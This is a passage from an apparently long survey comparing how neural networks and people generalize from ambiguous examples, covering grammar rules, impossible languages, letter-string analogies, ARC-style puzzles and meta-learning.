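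Next they tried to make the models use the other feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, explained each label, or changed half of the examples so that only the intended feature fit the labels. The table shows how often, on average, each model followed the less standard feature, such as length or topic, when the two features conflicted.

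| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful labels | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half of the examples settle the matter | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row is the most surprising, because text-davinci-002 switched rules only about half the time. A learner that took the labels at face value would have switched every time, just as a single purple circle labelled fep rules out going by shape. Explanations worked better than evidence from the labels. The model switched least where its original preference was strongest. For example, it kept classifying reviews by their opinion even when the examples showed that punctuation determined the label.

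The averages also hide large differences between features. On pairs of sentences from government documents and fiction, meaningful labels raised text-davinci-002's use of the source from 28.7% to 95.5% but slightly reduced its use of shared words, from 39.2% to 36.0%. Si and colleagues tested no people, so these results don't show how much the models' preferences differ from people's.

These models are several generations old, and their scores don't indicate how current models would perform. The experiments are still useful because they separately measure which feature a model uses by default and how easily a person can change that default. If the default is wrong but the model follows a short instruction, a user who notices that the task was ambiguous can correct it.

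### From one robin to all birds

Even a single fact can be underspecified. If robins have a certain kind of bone, it might be because they are robins, birds or animals. In 1990, the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues used examples like this to study property induction, which is how people extend a property from one category to another. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones are much more willing to believe that sparrows have them than that whales do.

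Language models seem to do something similar. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Simon Han and colleagues found broadly human-like patterns in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the prompt supplied the facts. But those models had already been trained on a great deal of text about real animals, so it is hard to distinguish inference from recall.

Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem with eight invented things, arranged in a family tree. Things on the same branch shared invented properties, and those on nearer branches shared more of them. The researchers mixed sentences stating these properties into the ordinary pretraining text of models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. The text never described the tree. One further property appeared with only one of the eight, as in "bisder chubbles bragely". The researchers then tested whether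 the models extended it to the bisder's closest relative, the ruper:

induction advantage = log P(close relative's property | ruper) − average log P(distant relatives' properties | ruper)

A positive score means the model extends properties more readily between close relatives than distant ones. The scores were positive, so the models had picked up the categories just by learning to predict text. When the researchers left out the shared properties, the advantage disappeared. They could also reconstruct the whole tree from the internal activity of one model, OLMo 2 1B.

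Models trained beforehand on more ordinary text extended the properties more strongly along the tree. But with the same amount of new text, larger models did so less than smaller ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorize each fact quickly and so have less need to group things together. As evidence, they found that larger models memorized the facts faster and generalized from them more slowly.

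The models' categories also changed with the evidence. The advantage faded after the new facts stopped appearing in training, and examples in the prompt that grouped things differently could override the categories a model had learned. By contrast, text-davinci-002 persisted in going by opinion. But the invented categories were new and the models had little training on them, whereas a huge amount of text probably supported the importance of opinion in reviews.

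These results suggest why a language model might extend facts about birds the way people do. It learns which things belong together from the properties they share in its training text, and people wrote most of that text with their own categories in mind. If the text grouped products by supplier, a model might extend a fact about one product to others from the same supplier, while a customer would extend it to products with the same use.

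### Asking what was meant

A learner can sometimes ask what a person has in mind instead of guessing. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who says they like reading about tennis. That person might follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve, and a few sample articles may not show which.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 ask people about their preferences for up to five minutes, then predict their answers to new cases. The study had 388 participants and covered recommending articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and checking whether email addresses are valid. For comparison, some participants instead wrote a description of what they wanted or labelled examples. GPT-4's questions often led to better predictions than the descriptions or labels did. People also reported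 that answering the questions took less effort and brought up considerations they hadn't thought of.

The researchers describe the aim as finding a way to specify the task that keeps this total low:

total cost = α × (the user's effort) + β × (disagreement between the model's choices and the user's)

The weights α and β reflect how much each problem matters. Asking may not be worth the user's time if a mistake would be trivial, but even an unlikely misunderstanding may justify a question if the mistake would be serious. A model whose bias differs from the user's can make up for it by asking more questions than a model that shares the user's bias would need.

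It matters which questions the model asks. If its guess is that a person is interested in professional tennis, asking about an article on Wimbledon won't rule out an interest in all sports, because the answer would be "yes" either way. Asking about an article on football would be more informative, just as 5, 9, 40 was a better test than 8, 10, 12. GPT-5.2-Chat's results on the word game suggest that newer models can choose such tests well when instructed to look for a hidden rule.

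Recognizing when to ask a question is a different skill. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to ask questions in their experiment. An ordinary request doesn't include that instruction, and a model that strongly favors one interpretation may not check it with the user.

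## Do networks choose the grammatical rule that children choose?

A child learning English hears statements like "The dog can swim" and questions like "Can the dog swim?" To turn a statement into a question, the child moves an auxiliary verb, such as "can", "does" or "has", to the front. The rule could be to move the first auxiliary in the sentence or to move the main clause's auxiliary. These are the same word in most sentences, so everyday questions fit both rules.

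The rules give different results when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, as in "The boy who has talked can read" (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023, *How poor is the stimulus?*).

| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Move the main clause's auxiliary | Can the boy who has talked read? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Has the boy who talked can read? |

Linguists call the first-auxiliary rule linear because it depends only on word order. They call the main-clause rule hierarchical because it requires knowing that "who has talked" belongs to the phrase about the boy. English speakers use the hierarchical rule, so the human choice here is also the intended extension.

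In 1987, the linguists Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found that children aged three to five also strongly favour the hierarchical rule. The children made many mistakes, but usually ones that fit this rule, such as saying the main auxiliary twice ("Can the boy who has talked can read?"). Later research found that children occasionally make mistakes that fit the linear rule.

In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear a question that rules out the linear rule, yet they all learn the hierarchical one. He concluded that they must be born with a bias towards hierarchical rules. Other researchers dispute how rare such questions are, or think that children could learn the rule with a more general bias, such as a preference for simplicity. Researchers can test whether a more general bias is enough by giving neural networks a grammatical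 version of the cue-conflict test, in which the training sentences fit both rules.

### Which designs favour the hierarchical rule

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained more than 3,500 networks on artificial sentences with a 75-word vocabulary. Most were recurrent networks, which process one word at a time. The networks learned to repeat some statements and turn others into questions. The training data included statements like "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" for the networks to repeat, but no examples of such statements being turned into questions.

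A network might pick the right auxiliary for reasons specific to questions, so the researchers added a second task, in which the network changes a sentence from the past tense to the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims", to agree with "zebra", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will write "swim".

The table shows how often the median network of each design followed the hierarchical rule. LSTMs and GRUs are two standard kinds of recurrent network. The networks in the first two rows use the same kind of attention, a mechanism for looking back at earlier words.

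| Design | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 5% | 0% |
| GRU with attention | 78% | 0% |
| GRU without attention, phrases marked by brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped network, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-shaped network, wrong trees | 5% | 7% |

LSTMs and GRUs tended toward opposite rules for questions here, although engineers often treat them as interchangeable. Only the network that combined words according to each sentence's correct grammatical tree generalized hierarchically on both tasks. It had a large advantage over a child, who has to work out the trees that the researchers supplied to the network. Still, its design did not force it to generalize hierarchically, since it learned the linear rule for questions perfectly when the examples required it.

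Even within one kind of recurrent network, the share of hierarchical answers on questions ranged from 17% to 90%, depending only on the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like grammar may require built-in grammatical structure, at least for a learner that has only text. Later work weakens this conclusion. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some networks with a stack (a memory that returns the most recently stored item first) clearly preferred the hierarchical rule for questions without receiving any syntax trees.

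### Speech to children and large amounts of text

Artificial sentences leave out most of what a child hears, so Yedetore and colleagues used transcripts of speech to North American children. The transcripts contained 9.6 million words, compared with the roughly 10 to 33 million that American children have heard by age three. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word, then checked which of six versions of each test question the models assigned the highest probability.

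The networks chose a version that fit the hierarchical rule only 26% (LSTMs) and 27% (transformers) of the time. Most often, they chose a question that copied the first auxiliary to the front and deleted the main one, such as "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" for "The dog who has seen a boy did try". Networks trained to turn statements into questions sometimes followed neither rule. With certain pairs of auxiliaries, they usually began the question with the same word, wherever it stood in the statement.

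These networks did not generalize from the transcripts as children generalize from speech. This difference doesn't show that children have an innate bias for hierarchy, because children also hear intonation, see what people are talking about and understand much of what is said. But the networks had an advantage too, because the transcripts were already divided into words, while children have to find the words in speech themselves.

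Networks trained on much more text choose the grammatical rule more often. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the original, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 underspecified tasks. In one, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", so the label could depend on grammar or on a single word.

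When only the grammatical feature could explain the labels, most of the models learned to use it, even after little pretraining. But when a surface feature explained the labels equally well, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly used that instead. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words showed a consistent grammatical bias, and even it often used the surface feature. The models could recognize grammatical features after far less pretraining than they needed to prefer them.

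A few examples that fit only one of the two rules could change which rule a model chose. In one task, a model could label sentences by whether they had an irregular past-tense verb or by whether they were in title case. The model pretrained on 30 billion words switched to the verb rule after 10 such examples in 10,000, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 to switch reliably. By contrast, when Si and colleagues put such examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 often kept using its original feature.

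Today's language models form English questions correctly, but this is weak evidence about their bias. Newspapers and books contain questions that rule out the linear rule, so training data drawn from much of the internet includes many of them.

### Training length, objective and data

Earlier researchers had found that transformers also prefer the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that those researchers had stopped training too early. A transformer soon gets all the ordinary sentences right, and training usually ends then. When Murty and colleagues continued training far beyond this point, average accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules rose from below 50% to around 80%. They call this structural grokking, after "grokking", a network's sudden success on new cases long after it has mastered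 its training examples. It happened most often in transformers of medium depth.

What the network is trained to predict also matters. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five training objectives on five grammatical tasks. Only language modelling, in which the transformer predicts every word of the statement and the question, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Transformers trained this way averaged about 75% on English questions, and some training runs reached 100%. Most objectives that scored only the answer did much worse. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when it had to predict every word, so McCoy and colleagues' results partly reflect their choice of objective.

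Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to a preference for the simplest account of all the data. "Move the first auxiliary" is a simple rule for a network that only has to choose the first word of a question, but a network that predicts whole sentences needs something closer to a grammar. A hierarchical grammar can describe a phrase such as "the newts who don't fly" once and use it as either subject or object, while a linear grammar needs separate rules for each position.

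To test the idea, the researchers wrote grammars of both kinds for a task in which the verb had to agree with a noun. They scored them with Bayes' rule in logarithmic form:

log P(grammar | data) = log P(grammar) + log P(data | grammar) + constant

The prior favours grammars with fewer rules. The table leaves out the constant, which is the same for every grammar, so the grammar with the score closest to zero ranks first. "Varied data" had 120 sentence patterns and "simple data" had 12.

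| Grammar | Prior, varied data | Fit, varied data | Total, varied data | Total, simple data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Any kind of word can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

On the varied data, the linear grammar fits slightly better but needs 63 rules, while the hierarchical grammar needs only 38, so the hierarchical grammar scores much better overall. Transformers trained on these data followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. On the simple data, the grammar with almost no structure scores best, and the transformers showed no preference between the linear and hierarchical rules. These results support the explanation, but they are only a correlation across two datasets, and a transformer need not contain anything like a written grammar.

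A network may also contain both the hierarchical and the linear rule at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that gave the hierarchical answer 30% of the time and removed some of its attention heads, the parts that pass information between words. Depending on which heads they removed, the remaining network either always or never gave the hierarchical answer. When they added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule.

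Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the rule a transformer learns depends on how many training sentences have one clause in the middle of another, as in "The boy who has talked can read". They varied the statements that the transformer had to repeat and kept the questions consistent with both rules. When no statements had this structure, none of 50 transformers with different random seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements had it, the transformers strongly favoured that rule.

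With mixed training data, the result depended on the random seed. Some transformers learned the hierarchical rule and scored 100% on the sentences that distinguish the rules, some learned the linear rule and scored 0%, and others never settled on either. All of them scored 100% on ordinary sentences. The same architecture trained on the same data can therefore learn either rule, and testing it on familiar kinds of sentences won't show which one it learned. The 15 copies of Inception also varied in their preference for shape, but only by degree, whereas some of these transformers learned opposite rules. Children reliably learn the same rule.

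Sentences with a clause inside the subject are important, and their likely scarcity in speech to children may help explain why the networks trained on that speech did so badly, even though they predicted every word. Sentences in such speech average only five words, which leaves little room for a clause inside the subject. Longer training might also have helped.

### Languages that people are not supposed to be able to learn

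A broader question is whether networks learn human-like languages more easily than others. In 2023, Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility".

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training small copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on English and on altered versions of it. They shuffled the words in some versions, either at random or in a fixed order for each sentence length, and reversed all or part of each sentence in others. In the subtlest version, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy books S". This rule depends on counting words, and linguists often claim that no human language has such a rule.

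GPT-2 learned to predict unaltered or nearly unaltered English best. Random shuffles were the hardest to predict, but the reversed and counting languages were only slightly harder than English. GPT-2 learned to predict where the marker would appear in the counting languages, though less well than when the marker came right after the verb.

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, meaning it learns a language more easily when words that help to predict each other are close together. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) supports this. In its experiments, both transformers and LSTMs had more trouble with languages in which the last few symbols were poor predictors of the next one.

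Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. They argue that the hard languages were hard because they were random or needlessly complex, and that almost any learner would struggle with them. They give more weight to the finding that models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. They add that models need vastly more text than children do, and that an attempt to give a network human-like biases beforehand did little to reduce this need.

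*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) cites the linguist Tim Hunter's objection that the experiment doesn't compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. Even in the version closest to English, the marker came right after the verb, which a learner could treat as a rule about word order. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) repeated the test with other languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages. Models often learned the impossible version more easily than the real language.

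The psychologists made their criticism in an exchange in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Futrell and Mahowald replied to it and other commentaries in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (April 2026). Both are co-authors of the GPT-2 study. They point out that every impossible language in that study was harder than English, though sometimes only slightly. They say that models share some human biases but not all, and that these biases are soft preferences, not limits on what a model can learn.

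They also question whether people are limited in this way. In a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. However, *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* cites the same study as evidence that people use different brain regions for possible and impossible languages, so they may reach similar scores by learning in different ways.

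Futrell and Mahowald's position fits the evidence better than the claim that models have no relevant bias, but the results from other languages make it uncertain how widely the preference for human-like languages holds. A bias towards locality can also conflict with a bias towards hierarchy. After "my zebra by the yaks", the correct verb is "swims", but a network that relied too heavily on nearby words would match the verb to "yaks" and write "swim".

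## Do networks complete analogies as people do?

If the string abc changes to abd, how should ijk change? Most people will say ijl, since the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. The same change is harder to make to xyz, because nothing comes after z. The solver has to find another way to describe what happened to abc. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented puzzles like this to study how people make analogies. *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* (2013) discusses five answers:

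| Answer | Rule |
|---|---|
| xya | Move the last letter one step along, treating the alphabet as a circle |
| xyd | Replace the last letter with d |
| xy | Move the last letter one step along, to nothing |
| xyy | Move the last letter one step along, bouncing back at the end of the alphabet |
| wyz | Move the first letter one step back |

All five rules fit the example in some way. One could even read the change as "turn c into d", which would leave xyz as it is.

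The reasoning behind wyz is the least obvious. Since abc sits at the start of the alphabet and xyz at the end, one can treat them as mirror images. "Last letter" then becomes "first letter", and "one step forward" becomes "one step back". Hofstadter calls such a substitution conceptual slippage, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

Many people answer xya and relatively few think of wyz, but most people who see all the options find wyz the most satisfying. Mitchell and Hofstadter, who built a program called Copycat to solve these puzzles, deliberately ruled out xya by giving Copycat an alphabet that doesn't wrap around. So an analogy has preferred answers more than correct ones, and people's first answer may not be the one they prefer on reflection. A solver's reported accuracy on such puzzles is therefore a measure of how often it agreed with the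 researchers.

### GPT-3 and the changed alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter-string puzzles to 57 students and a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. In harder puzzles, the new string also differed from the example in up to three ways. For instance, if abcd becomes abce, then iijjkkll should become iijjkkmm.

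GPT-3's odds of giving the expected answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had given the expected answer half the time, GPT-3 would have given it about 64% of the time. Its lead came mainly from the easiest puzzles, where the new string differed only in its letters. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle, with a correlation of 0.7.

However, GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in its training text. Researchers often check for this by changing the conditions of a task while keeping the reasoning the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls the result a counterfactual task. A model should do about as well on it as on the original if its method is general, and worse if its method depends on familiar conditions.

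Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet and made the steps two letters long. Their alphabet began x y l k w b, so xylk became xylkb, because b is two letters after k. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 students did about as well as on the original puzzles. GPT-3 still did reasonably well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, neither of which requires a letter that isn't already in the string.

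Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more gradually, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the easiest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people gave the expected answer 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's scores hardly changed across alphabets, but the models' scores fell, especially with symbols. On the hardest puzzles, people and models all did badly, with people at 26% and GPT-4 at 20%, so the contrast applies mainly to simple analogies.

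Lewis and Mitchell changed two other tests that Webb and colleagues had used. In one, the solver fills a gap in a three-by-three grid of digits. In the other, the solver decides which of two stories is more like a third, based on what causes what.

| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit grid, gap in the last cell | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grid, gap in a random cell | 77% | 48% |
| Digit grid, symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
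| Stories, better match listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, better match listed second | 78% | 72% |

The grid results show that making a task unfamiliar doesn't always lower a model's score. Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's score, but moving the gap lowered it by 33 percentage points. When the gap comes last, the model can continue the pattern, which is what its training prepared it to do. The effect of order on the story results is less certain because there were only 18 stories.

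### Was counting the problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled-alphabet puzzles also test counting, which language models are bad at, because a model has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet. They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to number the letters, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. Ordinary GPT-4 did much worse. A second new alphabet gave nearly the same result, so the model had probably not memorized the published puzzles.

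The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count. The researchers told ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length in writing, and some of its improvement could have come from that reasoning. Still, one result suggests that counting helped. Of ten puzzles that extended a string by a two-letter step, the version with code solved only the one in which it used code to measure the step.

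Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting. If f follows b in the new alphabet, a solver only has to notice this and doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came next in a changed alphabet, it was right every time. Their argument is convincing for one-letter steps, which most of their easiest puzzles used. Hodel and West's puzzles do require counting, but only up to two.

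The two sides were testing different abilities. A changed alphabet tests whether a solver can find a relation and apply it to letters in an unfamiliar order. Code lets the model translate that order into ordinary numbers, so it mainly has to find the relation. GPT-4's success with code is good evidence that it could find the relation the researchers intended. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 solved the puzzles as people do, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people don't need to write code to count.

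Many of the wrong answers were defensible readings of an underspecified puzzle, because they followed another rule that fit the example. For instance, if fghi becomes fghj, someone might change efgh to efgj by replacing the last letter with j. Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's wrong answers were of this kind, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Webb and colleagues found 46% for GPT-4 with code, but almost all of those cases came from two of the six kinds of change, so the comparison with people is rough.

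### Right answers and the rules behind them

The coloured-grid puzzles of ARC, discussed earlier under rule learning, are a visual counterpart to letter-string puzzles. *ARCANA* (2026) describes them as somewhat like two-dimensional versions of Copycat's puzzles. The related ConceptARC collection has simpler puzzles, each built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

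In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve 480 of these puzzles and state the rule they had used. They compared the models with people from an earlier study and sorted the stated rules into three groups: the rule the designer intended, another rule that fit all the examples, and a rule that did not fit them. The table shows how often each kind of rule accompanied a correct grid.

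| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Other rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

OpenAI's o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but for more than a quarter of its correct grids it gave a rule other than the intended one. Many of these rules were surface shortcuts. In one puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude listed the least frequent colours, sorted them by their code numbers and picked the second. In another, the task was to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which happened to identify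 the right shape in every example.

Whether people used the intended rule more often than the models depends on how one counts the unclassified answers. Of the people's rules that the researchers could classify, 91.1% were the intended ones. If people had used a shortcut in every unclassified answer, their figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since most people who gave a clear explanation described the intended rule, but the true gap between people and the models could be smaller than the classified answers suggest.

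The researchers also showed people the puzzles as coloured pictures but gave them to the models as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. A rule such as "find the largest colour" makes sense only to a solver that sees the digits. People given the digits might have used some of the same shortcuts, though the researchers did not test this. Even so, the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often.

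In more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the rule a model stated matched the grid it produced. The stated rule is therefore a reasonable guide to the model's answer, though the model may have used a different rule to reach it.

The wrong grids are more informative about underspecified tasks. When o3 got a grid wrong, 9.4% of its stated rules were the intended ones, applied incorrectly. Another 52.1% were unintended rules that still fit every example. These latter cases made up about an eighth of all the puzzles. The earlier study that reconstructed rules from wrong ARC answers found far fewer such cases, 6.7% for its more accurate model. The two studies used different puzzles, models and methods, so how often this happens remains uncertain. The earlier human study didn't collect rules for wrong grids, so there is no comparable figure for people.

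When the models were given pictures instead of digits, accuracy underestimated how often they found the intended rule. Gemini produced the correct grid for 5.8% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. It often misread the grid or failed to draw the result correctly. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model chose the rule a person would, since a model can also score well by using a shortcut.

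### What a solved benchmark proves

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) said that AI had not yet achieved the flexibility needed to solve ARC puzzles. Mitchell (2023) concluded in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained between people and the best AI systems.

Scores have since risen quickly. The best models now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles, which are now called ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, verified a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments. The best models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Astra had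 scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

These results refute the claim that neural networks can't work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. A network that succeeds by any method disproves that claim, even if it doesn't reason as people do. The ConceptARC results also count against the narrower claim that networks can't find the rules people have in mind. Across its different runs on digits, o3 produced the intended rule at least once for 86% of the puzzles, and at least one of the three models did so for 95%.

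However, a model that can find the intended rule may still use a different one that also fits the examples. Benchmarks can miss this because they usually check only the answer to a new grid, and several rules may give the same answer. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the only plausible outputs were a line along the top and a line down the right side, so a model with the wrong rule would still be right about half the time.

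High scores may also depend on a familiar format. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", a change that should not affect someone following the intended rule. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. These drops resemble the results with symbol alphabets and suggest that the model had learned something specific to the digits.

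A stricter test is to have models use the same rule in several ways. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had five models write a program for each rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three proprietary models produced the right grid for 84–89% of ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. But the five models passed all five tests on only 21–58% of those puzzles and 1–8% of a set of 50 new ones.

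Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a solver with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers also mostly used low reasoning settings and did not give people the five tests, so the results don't show that people would do better. Not all the failures come from following a different rule. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its answer contradicted its own program about four times in five, so those mistakes look more like slips in applying the rule.

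The study also includes a puzzle that two researchers extended differently. In the original examples, every grid is three cells wide, and the position of a grey cell in each row determines that row's new colour. The researchers had separately written programs to generate more examples. One kept the grids three cells wide, while the other allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both versions fit the original examples, but someone who had seen only those would have little reason to expect the wider version. A model that fails on wider grids may therefore have learned exactly what the examples supported.

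Another way to look for shortcuts is to test each rule on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with three examples and ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model they tested, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A benchmark with one test grid per puzzle would have counted many of the partly solved puzzles as solved.

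The number of examples made a large difference for a much smaller network that the researchers trained from scratch. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. The researchers suggest that with only three examples it may have learned partial rules or shortcuts. More examples would help if they ruled some of these out, as the purple circle labelled fep ruled out the shape rule.

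### Similar representations, different choices

Mondorf and colleagues also examined which puzzles the models represented as alike. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had read the examples, then checked whether the activity was more similar for two puzzles with the same label than for two with different labels. In the middle layers, it was more similar 73.4% of the time when the labels were operations, such as recolouring or moving something, and 64.5% of the time when they were ConceptARC's concepts, such as "inside and outside". Chance would be 50%. The model therefore grouped puzzles more by operation than by concept.

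The grouping by operation was almost as strong when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked similar, so appearance alone probably doesn't explain it. But they haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to choose its answers. They also didn't test people, who might group the puzzles by operation too.

Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, compared the choices and internal structure of a much wider range of learners. They tested more than 200 pretrained networks, macaques, US adults and children, and Tsimane people of the Bolivian Amazon. All did match-to-sample tasks, in which they saw a sample and picked the option that went with it. The three tasks were increasingly abstract. The first concerned how things look and what they mean, the second how regular a shape is, and the third the relations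 between things.

As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices moved further from those of adults. Yet the networks' internal similarity structure had something in common with that of every human group. The researchers take this to suggest that networks and people partly share a strategy. They propose that networks that don't behave like people may resemble an earlier stage of development or evolution.

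The shared structure is limited evidence for a shared strategy, because a network could represent both the appearance of two things and the relation between them, then choose by appearance where an adult would choose by relation. Similarly, the language models pretrained on different amounts of text could detect grammatical features long before they tended to use them. The resemblance to monkeys also doesn't show that networks are at an earlier stage of the same development, because two learners can both differ from adults in their choices for different reasons.

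The networks also differed in how closely they matched people, depending on their architecture, size, training method and whether that training included language. At least some of the gap between their choices and those of adults therefore comes from decisions that designers can change.

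## Can human-like generalization be trained into a network?

Researchers have changed how much networks rely on shape or texture, for example by repainting the training photographs or blurring those shown early in training. Meta-learning is a more direct approach that trains a network to learn by giving it many small tasks, so that it acquires a bias it can apply to new ones.

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, explain the method with an example like this:

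1. The network reads a few examples, such as "skip" means A, "jump" means B and "jump twice" means B B.
2. It then receives a query that combines familiar words in a new way, such as "skip twice".
3. The optimizer compares the network's answer with the right one, A A, and adjusts the weights.
4. The next task changes the meanings. If "jump" now means C, "jump twice" means C C.

Because the meanings keep changing, memorizing them doesn't help. The network does better by learning how to work out meanings from examples. Across all the tasks, training looks for the weights θ that make this probability as high as possible:

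p_θ(right answers | examples, queries)

After training, the network learns each new task in context, and its earlier practice acts much like a prior.

Irie and Lake argue that many classic failures of neural networks come from a lack of incentive and practice. Conventional training doesn't directly reward a network for using a new word in new combinations, so there is little reason to expect it to do this well.

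### Practising on invented words

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because they could not explain its systematicity. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", but nothing about a network guarantees that it will handle both.

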